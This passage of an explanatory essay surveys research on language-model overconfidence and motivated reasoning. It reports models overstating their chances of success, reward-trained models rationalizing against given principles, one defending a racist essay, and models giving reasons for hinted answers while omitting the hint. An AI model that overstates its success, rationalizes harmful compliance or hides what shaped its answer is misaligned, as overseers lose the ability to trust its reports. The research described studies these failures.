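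| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

More recently, *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before acting on a set of command-line tasks. The models overestimated their success rates by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points.

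Like the students' forecasts for their theses, these results could have causes other than wishful thinking. A model may have learned to sound confident from its training text, or may overlook ways that a program can fail. It will also seem overconfident if the tests reject some correct solutions. To find out whether reward is responsible, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward only one of them for succeeding, and compare each copy's forecasts with its results.

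Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models give higher estimates for their own solutions. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own solutions than for another model's, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's solutions than for its own. Every model's estimates were too high, whichever model had written the solution, so self-preference can't be the main explanation.

They also tried something close to Steiner's suggestion, telling the second agent to look for bugs instead of checking whether the solution was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave it 25%. The solution failed. Overall, hunting for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad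 solutions about equally, which made the model more cautious but no better at telling them apart. With Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates for bad solutions more, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

### Stated confidence, choices and internal states

A language model's stated probability of success may not reflect what it expects, so Barkan and colleagues also had models make decisions with money at stake. Each model was offered nine tasks, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one, and they repeated the series 512 times.

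Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many offers. By the fifth, it was accepting about half, the right proportion, and its profits rose. But its average estimate of its chance of success fell much less and stayed above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and made almost no profit.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, allowing for some risk aversion. This suggests that the models really were overconfident and didn't just report high probabilities. But Sonnet 3.5 resembled the writer who says she is 90% sure and won't bet on it, so perhaps it expected to succeed less often than it said and chose accordingly. As with the writer, offering it a choice between the task and a coin toss at the same stakes would help to test this.

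Researchers can also look inside a model more easily than they can look inside the writer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of small open models. They had the models answer questions repeatedly and trained a simple statistical tool to predict, from a model's internal activity, how often the model would get each question right. In one model, the tool's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. The pattern of activity that predicted the model's *stated* confidence was almost unrelated to the one that predicted its accuracy.

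When Miao and Ungar added to the second pattern, one model's average stated confidence on mathematics questions rose from 65% to 99%, and when they subtracted from it, the average fell to 23%. The model had no new evidence about its mathematical ability. If the two patterns are as separate as they look, this is more like changing what the writer tells her friends than what she would bet.

A pattern in a model's internal activity can carry information about how likely the model is to be right, even if the model never uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, declined to answer. The model's internal activity just before answering predicted its confidence fairly well, but predicted whether its answer was correct only slightly better than chance. After the researchers accounted for confidence, the remaining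 information about correctness in that activity did not help predict whether the model would decline. Its choices seem to have followed an internal estimate, which could be wrong, rather than hidden knowledge of the right answer. Both studies used single questions, so we can learn little from them about a model's expectations for a plan with many steps.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Reward can also train a language model to produce reasons for a conclusion that it would reach anyway. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used rewards to train five copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. One copy learned to recommend a smaller payment now over a larger one later, and another learned the opposite. A third learned to recommend safe options, a fourth risky ones, and a fifth learned to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each copy written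 principles that conflicted with what it had learned, and told it to reason through them before answering.

Over ten rounds of training, the copies followed the principles less and less. They increasingly misread the principles or played them down rather than openly rejecting them. One copy defended writing a racist essay on the grounds that the anger it caused would help combat racism. A second AI model rated from 1 to 5 how far each piece of reasoning was motivated, and these ratings rose in all five experiments. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the AI model's.

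The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In four of the five experiments, they told the model to give its view of the right answer before considering the principles, which encourages it to defend that view. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less steadily. The models were also recommending options and complying with requests, not forecasting their own success. Still, the experiments show that reward can shape reasoning directly, whereas the delivery robot's reward could affect its world model only by changing where it drove.

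Written reasoning can also follow a conclusion that the model has in effect already reached. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. Models often switched to the suggested answer and gave reasons for it without mentioning the hint. The researchers used a model's internal activity before it had written anything to predict whether it would switch, and their predictions were about as accurate as those of another AI model that had read all the reasoning.

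Switching to a hinted answer doesn't by itself show motivated reasoning in the human sense, because a hint isn't a desire and following an expert can be sensible. It is more suspicious that the models' stated reasons leave out the hint that changed the answer. The hints also had less influence on more tightly constrained questions, just as people's wishes have less influence when the evidence is clear. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and gave way much more often on common-sense questions.
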